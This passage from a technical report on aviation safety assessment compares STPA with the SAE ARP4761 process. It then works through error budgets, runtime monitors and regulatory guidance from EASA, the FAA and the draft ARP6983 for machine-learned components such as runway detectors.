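Wilkinson, Hall and colleagues, including Leveson, reviewed a dozen publicly documented accidents and incidents in their report for the FAA, *Identify Safety Issues in Integration of Complex Digital Systems* (2020). Typically, one system produced bad data and the systems downstream responded exactly as their requirements specified. Checking software against its requirements under DO-178C does not help when the requirements are incomplete. They also warn that two teams can interpret the same data item differently, which is often hard to detect.

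Neither work shows how common such accidents are. Leveson writes that there are hundreds, but examples chosen because no part failed cannot show what share of all accidents happen without a failed part.

### System-theoretic process analysis, step by step

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is a four-step method that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts ask which commands would be dangerous and why a person or computer might give them.

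Analysts first define the losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome they want to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft*, used only two hazards for a military helicopter and defined neither in terms of a failure: the helicopter comes too close to terrain or another aircraft, or the crew cannot control it. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the aircraft must keep an adequate distance from anything it could hit".

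**2. Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands going down and feedback going up. For the S18's brakes, the crew would be at the top, the control unit below them, and the valves and wheels at the bottom. The diagram can also include the airline and the regulator. Each controller, human or automatic, bases its actions on a *process model*, its representation of the state of what it controls. Accidents often happen when this model is wrong.

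**3. Identify the unsafe control actions.** For each command, analysts consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table gives illustrative examples of these for the S18's control unit, assuming the unit can also brake automatically after landing.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking command after touchdown, although the crew armed the automatic brakes | Overrun |
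| Wrongly given | Braking command during takeoff, above V1 | The aircraft can neither take off nor stop in time |
| Given too early or too late | Braking command before the wheels touch the runway | Locked wheels and burst tyres |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking command ends while the aircraft is still moving fast | Overrun |

**4. Work out the causal scenarios.** Analysts ask why the controller might give the unsafe command, or why a correct command might have no effect. For the first row of the table, they might write down three scenarios.

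- A wheel-speed sensor breaks, so the control unit never receives a sign of touchdown. A failure modes and effects analysis would find this too.
- The wheels skim over water while a crosswind keeps weight off one landing gear. Every sensor reports accurately, but the program's rules still classify the aircraft as flying.
- Green pressure has dropped, and the selector valve has switched to the blue circuit, where only the pedals can operate the brakes. The crew have missed the change, so they keep their feet off the pedals and wait for the automatic brakes.

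The second scenario leads to a requirement that braking begin within a set time after touchdown, even on a wet runway in a crosswind. Engineers could meet it by accepting a touchdown signal from either landing gear alone. But one false signal could then apply the brakes in the air, the unsafe control action in the third row of the table. So engineers have to check each remedy against all the other unsafe control actions.

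### The MIT comparison

In 2014, Leveson, Wilkinson, Fleming, Thomas and Tracy compared STPA with the SAE process, using ARP4761's wheel-brake example. Abrecht and colleagues, including Leveson, summarise the differences.

The SAE analysis produced mainly numerical requirements, together with development assurance levels and requirements to keep failures independent. STPA produced requirements for what the brakes must and must not do, including some that address hazards not caused by any failure. The SAE analysis left software out of the calculation and relied on DO-178C to make the programming more rigorous, while the MIT team derived specific safety requirements for the software.

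The two analyses also handled the crew differently. According to the summary, ARP4761 places pilots outside the system and treats them mainly as people who limit the damage when equipment fails. In STPA the crew are part of the control structure, so analysts ask why a sensible pilot might do the wrong thing, as in the blue circuit scenario. A fault tree could include the loss of green pressure, but it would normally have no event for a crew who reasonably expect the brakes to come on.

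ARP4761 emphasises redundancy and monitors as remedies, while the MIT team thought that STPA could also suggest ways to remove a hazard.

This is good evidence that the two methods lead engineers to different questions, but weaker evidence that STPA makes aircraft safer. The SAE example exists to teach a procedure, and a manufacturer's real analysis would be far longer and would draw on specialists, simulators and service records. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Matthew Squair pointed out that the MIT team had only rerun a printed example. Peter Ladkin replied that this is a standard way to compare methods. He agreed that engineers need something better than the traditional methods, but was wary of generalising from this case.

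The MIT team included the method's inventor, and its members knew the results of the SAE analysis before they started. The output also had no probabilities. An STPA can list the wet-runway scenario without indicating whether it will happen once a year or once in the life of the fleet.

### Evidence from other comparisons

Abrecht and colleagues compared STPA with a separate team's analysis of a real helicopter, the UH-60MU Black Hawk, which is a better test than a textbook example. They covered only the warnings for the electrical and flight control systems. They report that STPA found every cause in the other team's analysis, along with others involving design flaws, human behaviour and interactions between components.

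Leveson claims more broadly in the handbook that, in every evaluation done by then, STPA found everything the older methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. Results from outside her group are less one-sided. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared STPA with failure modes and effects analysis on a collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results from both.

The FAA sponsored the largest trial of STPA with regulators, described in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024). About 20 FAA specialists and others from EASA, NASA, the Brazilian regulator ANAC and the International Civil Aviation Organization took part. They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that companies had already assessed by the standard process. The organisers then revealed problems found in service that neither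 the participants nor the original teams had known about. According to the report, the participants had found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked.

All the participants thought STPA added something to current practice, and most thought it would have caught the problems with the 737 MAX more reliably. Their judgment on the MAX is weaker evidence than the exercise with undisclosed problems, because they already knew what had gone wrong. Thomas is also a co-author of the handbook, and the report gives no count of the known problems the participants found or missed. No one tried STPA on a complete certification project.

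The participants also said that companies have little reason to tell regulators about new hazards they find with a new method until regulators have a policy on such findings. Disclosing a hazard could lengthen the certification, while a competitor that used only the standard method would have nothing to report.

### Whether the SAE process already covers these hazards

As far as effects are concerned, the SAE process's functional hazard assessment (FHA) already covers malfunctions and unwanted operation, which overlap heavily with the table of unsafe control actions. For example, an FHA should contain a row for thrust reversers that will not open after landing, whatever the reason.

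Engineers identify the causes of a hazard later, using fault trees, and most of the basic events in these trees are failures of parts. An engineer can also include a circumstance such as a flooded runway, but only if they think of it. Leong and colleagues found that even ARP4761's own entry on braking left the danger of hydroplaning unclear.

Companies following ARP4754 are also supposed to find unsafe requirements during validation, when they check that their requirements are correct and complete. The designers of the reverser software could have asked what it would do when the wheels were skimming without needing a new method. But an instruction to check for completeness does not show engineers how to find what is missing. STPA gives them a systematic list of questions, so it can reasonably be seen as one way to do the validation that ARP4754 already requires.

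STPA's lack of probabilities is harder to answer. Section 25.1309 requires a catastrophic condition to be extremely improbable, and a regulator needs some basis for deciding that a design is safe enough. STPA analysts can show that they have a remedy for every scenario on their list, but not how much risk remains or how complete the list is. The SAE process has no failure rate for software errors either, so the difference is smaller than it first appears. But engineers have useful failure rates for pumps, valves and wiring, and replacing them with a list of scenarios would discard information. Thomas and Van Houdt acknowledge that regulators still have to define how far STPA can satisfy existing requirements. As of their report, the FAA had no guidance for companies that want to submit an STPA and no detailed criteria for reviewing one.

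### What SAE has published

SAE now has general documents on STPA, but it has had more difficulty with its guidance for civil aircraft. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), known as J3187, first appeared in February 2022 as advice for the car industry. A revision in May 2023 extended it to any industry.

In March 2025 SAE published J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (SAE International, 2025), a 42-page standard that sets out what an analysis must include to count as an STPA. Practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years on it, according to *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025).

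AIR6913 is a draft document for companies that use ARP4754 and ARP4761. It would explain how STPA, which the draft describes as a "supplemental lens", can support each of them. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, March 2025) reports that 48 of the 80 S-18 committee members who voted for or against the draft approved it, which is 60% and short of the required 75%. The opponents had all proposed wording that they would accept, and the drafting group was meeting monthly to work through the comments before another ballot. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) had already listed AIR6913 alongside published standards, so a reader can easily mistake it for finished guidance.

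The scope note of ARP4761A allows for STPA as an alternative process, but a company that relies on STPA still has to persuade its regulator to accept it.

### Using the two methods together

The SAE methods will usually be enough for a simple hydraulic or mechanical system with a long service record. STPA is most useful where software makes decisions, where several systems exchange data, or where pilots and automation share control. It is also useful before engineers have chosen any parts, because they can draw the control structure from the functions alone.

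A company that uses both could combine the results in this way.

1. Compare the STPA hazards with the rows of the FHA, and add a row for any effect that the FHA lacks.
2. Give each unsafe control action the severity class of the failure condition it leads to. This shows which scenarios matter most and which development assurance level applies.
3. Put scenarios that involve a failed part into the fault tree, with a failure rate and an exposure time.
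4. Turn scenarios without a failed part into requirements, and trace each one to a design change and a test. Do not invent a probability for them.
5. Where a scenario depends on what the crew know or expect, add it to the list of assumptions about crew action and test it in a simulator.
6. Check in the other direction too. If a minimal cut set matches no scenario, the control structure probably leaves something out.

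In the brake example, engineers include the broken sensor in the fault tree, write a software requirement to address the skimming wheels, and use a simulator to test the case where the crew wait for the automatic brakes. If they cannot find a remedy for the skimming wheels, they should still include the scenario, even though it has no failure rate. They can treat the wet runway as a condition the aircraft is designed to handle, which gives it a probability of 1, and then check whether the remaining brakes can stop the aircraft.

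The quality of an STPA depends heavily on the team. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend that a facilitator with years of experience lead the work, and say that many engineers find the change of mindset the hardest part. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA of an important information system. The analysis was not meeting its sponsor's expectations, even though the team was very talented. An assessor who receives an STPA should therefore check it against J3307, then pick a few commands from the control structure and see whether the analysts considered all four ways each could be unsafe.

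## Putting a machine-learned component into the assessment

Suppose an aircraft uses a camera and a neural network to find the runway. Training software adjusted the network's weights, which may number in the millions, until its outputs matched the labels on a large collection of pictures, without anyone writing rules for what a runway looks like.

Engineers can start assessing this aircraft in the usual way. It needs guidance to the runway whether that comes from a radio beam or a neural network, and false guidance near the ground is equally dangerous either way. The hazard, its severity class and its probability limit therefore stay the same. Engineers can also develop the processor and the code that runs the network to the ordinary standards, but they run into difficulties when they try to show that the network itself is good enough.

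### What the usual methods cannot do

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) explains why DO-178C's tracing of requirements to code doesn't work for a neural network. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, different images activate different sets of weights, and the weights' values come from the training data. A company would therefore have to trace its requirements to the data as well. Code coverage doesn't help much either, because almost every image runs through the same multiplications and additions.

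A network's behaviour outside its training data is also unspecified. Programmers can specify what ordinary software must do when a sensor reading is out of range. A network trained on dry runways in daylight will still produce an output for a snow-covered runway at night, but no requirement or training example specifies what that output should be.

Finally, the network can give a wrong output even when nothing has failed. Once training has ended, the same image always produces the same output, so a network that misses a runway in one picture will miss it every time it is given that picture. In the FAA's terms, this is closer to a development error than to a failure. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) counts a wrong output as a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it well enough to prevent an unsafe action.

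### Judging the model by its outputs

The FAA circular notes that a system's design may be very complex while its potential malfunctions are easy to predict, as with the wind shear warning described earlier. A runway detector is similar. It can miss a runway, report one that isn't there, or put a real one in the wrong place. An assessor can grade each of these malfunctions without understanding the model's weights.

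Durand and colleagues deliberately treat the network as a closed box. They argue that network designs are too numerous and change too quickly for regulators to certify each one, and compare their approach to qualifying hardware by its performance.

This gives the assessor a list of malfunctions but does not show how often they will happen. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) objects that assurance of a neural network often involves little more than testing it on data held back from training. It instead examines the internal features of a network that locates the corners of a runway, and separates those that represent geometry from those that represent incidental style. If a network relied on the runway's shape and not on the colour of the grass, engineers would have some reason to expect it to work at a new airport, but they would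 still need a failure rate for the fault tree.

### The procedure

1. Define the operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For a runway detector, this includes the airports, distances, approach angles, light and weather, and how often each occurs.
2. List the ways the output can be wrong (missed, false or misleading) and grade the effects of each.
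3. Put each dangerous kind of wrong output into the fault tree as a basic event. If the top event is catastrophic, model error should not be a minimal cut set by itself.
4. Work down from the probability limit to the error rate the model may have.
5. If the model cannot meet that rate alone, add a monitor or a conventional backup.
6. Gather evidence from data that the developers have not used, and check that the data represent the whole operational design domain.

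Accuracy scores can hide the distinctions in the second step. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by French industrial and academic specialists, gives the example of a car that detects pedestrians. The usual training methods penalise a missed pedestrian and a false detection equally, although the first could kill someone and the second causes needless braking.

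The fourth step often requires converting units, because developers measure errors per image or per object, while the safety limit is per hour or per flight. In another example from the same source, a model misses one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where a car meets an obstacle every minute, that is 0.06 failures per hour. In the countryside, with one obstacle per hour, the same model fails 60 times less often.

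### A worked example for landing

The numbers in this example are invented. An aircraft lands using a neural network that calculates its position from camera images. An undetected error in this position may cause the aircraft to touch down beside the runway. The engineers classify this error as hazardous and limit its probability to 1 in 10 million per landing. A monitor checks the calculated position and abandons the landing if it finds an error.

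The hazard requires both a model error and a miss by the monitor, so the fault tree has an AND gate. If the monitor misses 1 error in 1,000, the model may be wrong on 1 landing in 10,000:

10⁻⁷ / 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 independent landings without a model error, according to the zero-failure formula used for software. The company needs new evidence if it retrains the model.

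The result depends heavily on the monitor.

| Share of model errors the monitor misses | Hazard per landing if the model errs on 1 in 10,000 | Model error rate that would meet the limit | Error-free landings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| All (no monitor) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |

Suppose the engineers tested the monitor by inserting random errors into the calculated position, and it caught 999 out of 1,000. In service, most of the model's errors happen when low sun reflects off a wet runway. The monitor uses the same camera, so the glare makes it miss 1 in 10 of these errors. The hazard is then 100 times more likely than the limit allows, although both test results were correct. The fault tree needs the probability that the monitor misses an error *given that the model has made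 one*, but the engineers measured the probability that it misses a randomly inserted error.

The probability that the monitor misses an error is hard to measure directly. To show that it misses no more than 1 in 1,000 real errors, the engineers would need about 3,000 real errors, and the monitor would have to catch them all. At one error per 10,000 landings, collecting them would take 30 million landings, as many as the company would need without a monitor. Engineers can look for difficult images or generate them in a simulator, but then they have to argue that the errors these images cause resemble the ones that will happen in service.

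### Choosing a monitor that fails differently

Delseny and colleagues describe monitors that check a model's inputs, outputs or internal activity. For example, a monitor might raise an alarm when images differ too much from the training data, or when the network shows a pattern of activity that never occurred in training. In 2021 they considered such methods ongoing research, with no guarantee of reliability. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that monitoring methods often come from separate research communities. It proposes a common framework and tests it on runway detection during landing.

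The landing system that Durand and colleagues describe discards detections with a confidence score below 0.7, tests whether the runway's corners form a plausible shape, looks for sudden jumps in position, and compares the result with satellite navigation and the airport's radio guidance. Some of these checks are more independent than others. The confidence score comes from the same network as the detection, and Delseny and colleagues warn that a network can give a high score to a wrong answer. Satellite navigation does not use the camera, so glare cannot disable both it and the camera.

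A second neural network is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because some pictures may be hard for any network, even if engineers train the second one on different data or give it a different structure. Similarly, some inputs were hard for many of Knight and Leveson's separately written programs. Delseny and colleagues call it a challenge to estimate how far such differences prevent both networks from failing together.

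A conventional backup avoids part of this problem. The monitor can switch to a simpler controller that performs less well but that engineers can check by established methods. However, companies often choose machine learning for tasks that no conventional program does as well.

### The emergency-braking study

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) applies the SAE process to a system that detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) corrects part of that analysis and works out the requirements for the system's neural network in more detail.

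Pai considers only the warning to the crew, not automatic braking. The pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs, so a missing warning is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. From this limit, the 2024 study set a budget for missed signs of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. It assumed an average of two signs per flight, so it halved the budget to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

The 2024 study treated a missed sign as a loss of the warning function. Pai classifies it as a malfunction because the warning can be absent while all the equipment is working. In his fault tree, a basic event represents insufficient performance by the machine-learned component. He acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice, in which basic events are hardware failures.

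The next task is to convert a limit per sign into a limit per image. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the network must detect a sign from no more than 85 metres away. During the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds, the aircraft covers about 46 metres, and it needs another 20 metres to stop. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six images, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.

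If the network misses each image with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of missing the sign is:

Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up from i = 7 to i = 12

Here C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The result reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement for p at 0.1, which gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵. By this calculation, a network that misses one image in ten would be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000.

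The 2024 study used a different formula, the Poisson distribution, and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five detections. Pai considers the justification for these values weak. They would give a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ under his formula, twice the limit.

### Why video frames are not independent trials

The 12 images show the same sign, in the same light, within about a second. If mud covers the sign in the first image, it also covers the sign in the twelfth. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images or misses it in all 12. The probability of missing the sign is then 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

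Much weaker dependence can still put the system over the limit. If glare hides one sign in 1,000 for the whole 1.2 seconds, and all other misses are independent, the share of images missed rises only from 10% to about 10.1%, which a test would hardly detect. But the glare alone makes the system miss signs five times as often as the limit allows.

The formula's leniency is another reason to doubt it. If the limit were 100 times stricter, the network would have to reduce its miss rate only from 12.4% to about 6%. Almost all of the extra safety would come from the assumption that the images are independent.

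Pai acknowledges that the assumption is false, but says that he uses it only to set the requirements and that engineers must verify the system on realistic, dependent images. This defence is reasonable if they test the per-sign requirement as well as the per-image one. Meeting the per-image limit does not guarantee meeting the per-sign limit, although Pai's argument that the requirements are valid "by construction" can suggest that it does. Testing the per-sign limit directly would take about 15,000 encounters with signs without a miss.

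Dependence also affects how much test data engineers need. Pai calculates that they need at least 26,393 independent samples to be 99.9% sure that the measured miss rate is within 0.012 of the true one. If they counted every image as independent, they could collect that many from about 2,200 encounters with signs. In the landing example, a camera that takes 30 images a second would record 30,000 images in 17 one-minute approaches, but the engineers would have tested only 17 landings.

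The paper does not test a detector against these requirements, so it does not show how close a real one would come to meeting them. It also leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

### A runway detector that missed its target

Durand and colleagues compare a requirement with an estimated failure rate, and their paper includes a notional hazard table. Two of them worked at Xwing, which was developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

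| Function | Failure | Class | Limit per approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide attitude | Wrong pitch angle | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide heading | Loss of heading | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ |
| Provide location | Wrong latitude | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Determine height above ground | Loss of estimate | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ |
| Detect the runway | Runway not detected | Major | 10⁻⁴ |

Only the last function uses machine learning. It is classified fairly leniently because other systems also guide the aircraft and check the network's output. The limit of 10⁻⁴ is ten times looser than the FAA's figure for a major condition on an airliner, though Xwing's Cessna Caravans are too small for that figure to apply.

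The engineers trained the detector on 23,442 real images and 5,000 synthetic ones. They included every runway the aircraft was expected to use, which they call "healthy" overfitting. A separate team kept the test images away from the developers, and no landing contributed images to both sets. The detector scored 0.99 out of 1 for locating the runway's corners on the validation images, which developers use to choose between versions, but that score does not measure how often it would fail on an approach.

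They estimated this with Bayesian safety validation. The software picks a set of conditions, in this case a distance from the runway and an angle of descent, and runs the detector on a simulated image. It uses the results to predict where the detector fails, then picks the next conditions to improve the prediction. Finally, it weights each failure by how often an aircraft would meet those conditions.

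The estimate was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per approach, 58 times the limit. Durand and colleagues had stopped the search early, after 33 rounds, to show what a company might do about a failed requirement, so the figure illustrates the method and doesn't assess the finished detector. They suggest that the company could use the detector only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit; retrain it using general descriptions of the failures, but not the test images themselves; or make test flights to check the simulator's predictions. The first option is the simplest, but the aircraft would then need other guidance further out.

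The test set has 3,488 real images, but they come from only nine flights. If each flight made one landing and the detector worked every time, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than 28% of landings. Almost all the evidence for a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ would have to come from the simulator, so engineers need to check the simulator as carefully as the network.

### Newer designs

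*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a way to avoid sampling for some functions. A neural network stores a compressed version of a large aviation dataset, and a lookup table stores the inputs for which the network is known to give a wrong output, so a poor network only makes the table longer. This suits functions where engineers already have the right answer for every stored input and can check them all. It cannot work the same way for a camera, because nobody can list every image of a runway.

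In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues examine a system that uses machine learning to help align an aircraft with the runway. They carry out safety assessments at several levels to find failure conditions that arise from the nature of machine learning. They combine these assessments with Overarching Properties, an approach in which a company argues from stated premises that its system has a few broad properties. One of these, intent, concerns whether the developers understood what they were supposed to build.

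### Whether a model's error has a probability

All these calculations treat a wrong output as a random event. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that software failures are systematic, not random, because they result from the design and only a design change can correct them. According to the paper, trying to measure them as random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design problem.

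By contrast, *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes that engineers include a model's error in the hazard analysis as a probability. To be cautious, they would use a statistical upper bound on the error rate for new data instead of the measured rate.

Pai argues that the network can be given a probability of failure because its inputs vary randomly, even though the network does not. This is the total probability of receiving an input that the network gets wrong. Butler and Finelli made the same argument for ordinary software. Daniels and Tudor's objection about stored information has less force here because Pai's network keeps no memory of earlier images.

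However, the probability of failure depends on where the aircraft flies. Suppose a detector fails only in low sun, which occurs on 1 landing in 10,000. If the airline adds a route where low sun occurs on 1 landing in 100, the detector will fail 100 times as often on that route as on the others, even though the network has not changed. A probability of failure is therefore meaningful only for a stated operational design domain, and only while conditions in service match it.

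Delseny and colleagues take a middle position. They think machine-learned models have both random and systematic errors, and that existing software standards do not deal properly with the combination. They also show that training data alone can prove little about how a network will perform in operation. Under one standard bound, guaranteeing that a network's error rate in operation is within 10⁻⁵ of its rate in training could take about 10¹⁵ examples. Testing a finished network on fresh data needs far fewer examples, but they must still represent real operation.

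Using a probability makes sense when the permitted failure rate is not too low and the company can collect enough independent trials. Engineers need the probability to decide how reliable the monitor has to be. But the critics are right that an average can hide a design problem. A detector that fails on 1 landing in 10,000 might fail on every sunset landing at one airport, leaving those passengers dependent on the monitor alone. The FAA limits this kind of concentrated risk for latent failures, and engineers could do something similar for models by setting an error limit for each part of the operational design domain. When they find a condition in which the model regularly fails, they should correct the model or exclude the condition, even if the average failure rate is within the overall limit.

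## What aviation regulators and standards bodies ask of machine learning

A company that has worked out an error limit for its neural network still has to persuade a regulator to accept its evidence. As of October 2026, the industry standard for such evidence is a draft, the European rules are a proposal, and the FAA has been deciding applications one at a time. All three keep the ordinary hazard assessment and severity classes, and all three start with models that stop learning before they are used in flight and whose errors would do limited harm.

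### The draft industry standard

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have worked together on AI since 2019. They first set out where the existing standards fall short, in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). They are now writing a standard that SAE will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324.

The committee presented its seventh draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides, 2025). The draft applies to aircraft with or without a crew and to air traffic control equipment on the ground. It allows only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, and the model may not change once it is in service. The draft does not cover cybersecurity or human factors.

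Engineers still carry out the functional hazard assessment and assign development assurance levels. The new guidance applies once they assign a task to a "machine learning constituent", meaning one or more models together with the data processing they need. For a runway detector, the constituent might include both the network and the code that resizes the camera images. Engineers assess the constituent as a single unit, which makes sense because a resizing error could spoil the output of a well-trained network.

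In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the process as a W, made of one V for the model and another for its installation. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace.

1. Engineers derive requirements for the constituent from the system requirements they wrote under ARP4754B.
2. They set quality criteria for the data, collect it, and divide it into training, validation and test sets.
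3. They train the model and verify both the model and the data against the requirements.
4. Programmers and circuit designers build the constituent for the aircraft, following DO-178C and DO-254.
5. Engineers check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one did, then verify the whole system.

The last check is necessary because developers train a model on powerful computers, and the aircraft's smaller ones may not reproduce its results exactly. Testing each piece of software or hardware separately would not reveal such a difference.

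The committee's slides treat a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and describe only the hardware as failing at random. They also equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted level of error. These statements are compatible if a "correct" model is one whose error rate stays within its limit. Even if a model is classed as correct, the engineers who draw the fault tree still need its error rate.

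### The ceiling at level C

Companies cannot use the draft for anything above level C, the level normally assigned to a function whose worst failure would be classed as major. However, ARP4754A lets a company pair a level C part with an independent level A part, so in principle a neural network could contribute to a function whose failure could be catastrophic, provided a conventional monitor could always prevent the catastrophe.

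Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA does not allow a lower level simply because a learned component is part of a larger system, so a company shouldn't count on that argument. To justify a lower level, it would have to show that the monitor is independent of the learned component, which is hard if both use the same camera.

### Whether the standard is out

ED-324 had not been published by October 2026. The first SAE ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Separate reports on human factors and information security have the same target date. Reports on use cases and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027. The committee intends to cover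 reinforcement learning in a second edition.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they leave to people. It set out the levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026). The examples below are illustrative.

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no direct user and no link to a decision | A program that sorts recorded engine data |
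| 1 | Assists a person who takes in information or decides | A camera system that points out nearby aircraft to the pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | A system that changes altitude while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A cargo drone that chooses its own route |

A company has to classify its system by severity as well as by level, because these levels do not measure severity. A Level 1 system that misleads a pilot close to the ground may be more dangerous than a Level 3 drone over unpopulated land.

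EASA explains what it expects in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed Issue 3, which extends the guidance to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules or stored knowledge. The consultation closed on 12 August. Developers can train a reinforcement learning model by trial and error in a simulator and then fix its weights, so the model does not have to learn in flight.

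### What EASA asks for

The central idea is learning assurance, which extends development assurance to training. The company has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs at a specified level, including on new and disturbed inputs. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives.

The data must suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and the company must check that they are complete, accurate and correctly labelled. It must also document how it produced each version of the model, from the raw data through the training runs to installation. This record serves some of the same purposes as tracing code to requirements in ordinary software. For example, if a detector misses snow-covered runways, engineers can use the record to check whether the training set contained any.

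EASA wants quantified bounds on generalisation, which is how well a model will perform on inputs it has never seen. It expects companies to combine tests on independent data with theoretical analysis. The theory may not help much at low error rates, where the bound that Delseny and colleagues examined requires far too many examples. EASA's research project MLEAP looked for more practical methods.

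Engineers and certifiers need explanations that let them find faults in the model and justify its behaviour, while a pilot or controller needs to understand an output in time to use it. A vision system might, for example, highlight the part of the image that influenced its answer. EASA expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain the model. EASA also expects the system to record data for investigators and for monitoring in service.

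EASA initially accepts only models trained offline by supervised learning, and no learned constituent may contain level A or B items.

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA can make them binding on a particular project. It did so in a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after companies proposed to include neural networks in aircraft under its rules for small aeroplanes. The condition requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper. EASA issued it because it considered that the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability or the ethical assessment of AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists privacy, unfair bias and the risk that people lose skills among the ethical topics in EASA's current work.

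General rules will take longer. In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. It proposes common specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics in systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

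### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out a strategy instead of detailed rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA wants companies to use the existing certification process except where it is clearly inadequate, and to begin with low-criticality functions. Experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights can provide early experience. The FAA also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with the people who design and build the system.

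The roadmap distinguishes *learned* AI, which developers train and then leave unchanged, from *learning* AI, which continues to adapt in operation. The first approvals are for learned AI only. The distinction matters because test results apply only to the version tested. If each aircraft's network kept learning, the fleet would soon be using versions that nobody had tested, and two aircraft of the same type might respond differently to the same runway.

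In a series of meetings with industry, the FAA described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects a company to set requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them.

- Precision is how closely the outputs match the expected outputs in the data used to build the model.
- Behaviour covers outputs both inside and outside the operational design domain. The FAA calls the latter unintended behaviour.
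- Expected error is a statistical measure of how wrong the model will be in use.
- The level of confidence states, in numbers, how good the model's output is.
- Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Data completeness means that the data cover all the valid inputs.

The FAA expects to keep updating the roadmap, but it works out much of the detail with applicants. It records agreements on new technology in issue papers, each for a specific project. A company can therefore proceed without waiting for a general standard, but the next company may not get the same terms. The research report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which covers work that ended in September 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

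### The three approaches compared

| Question | Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | EASA | FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
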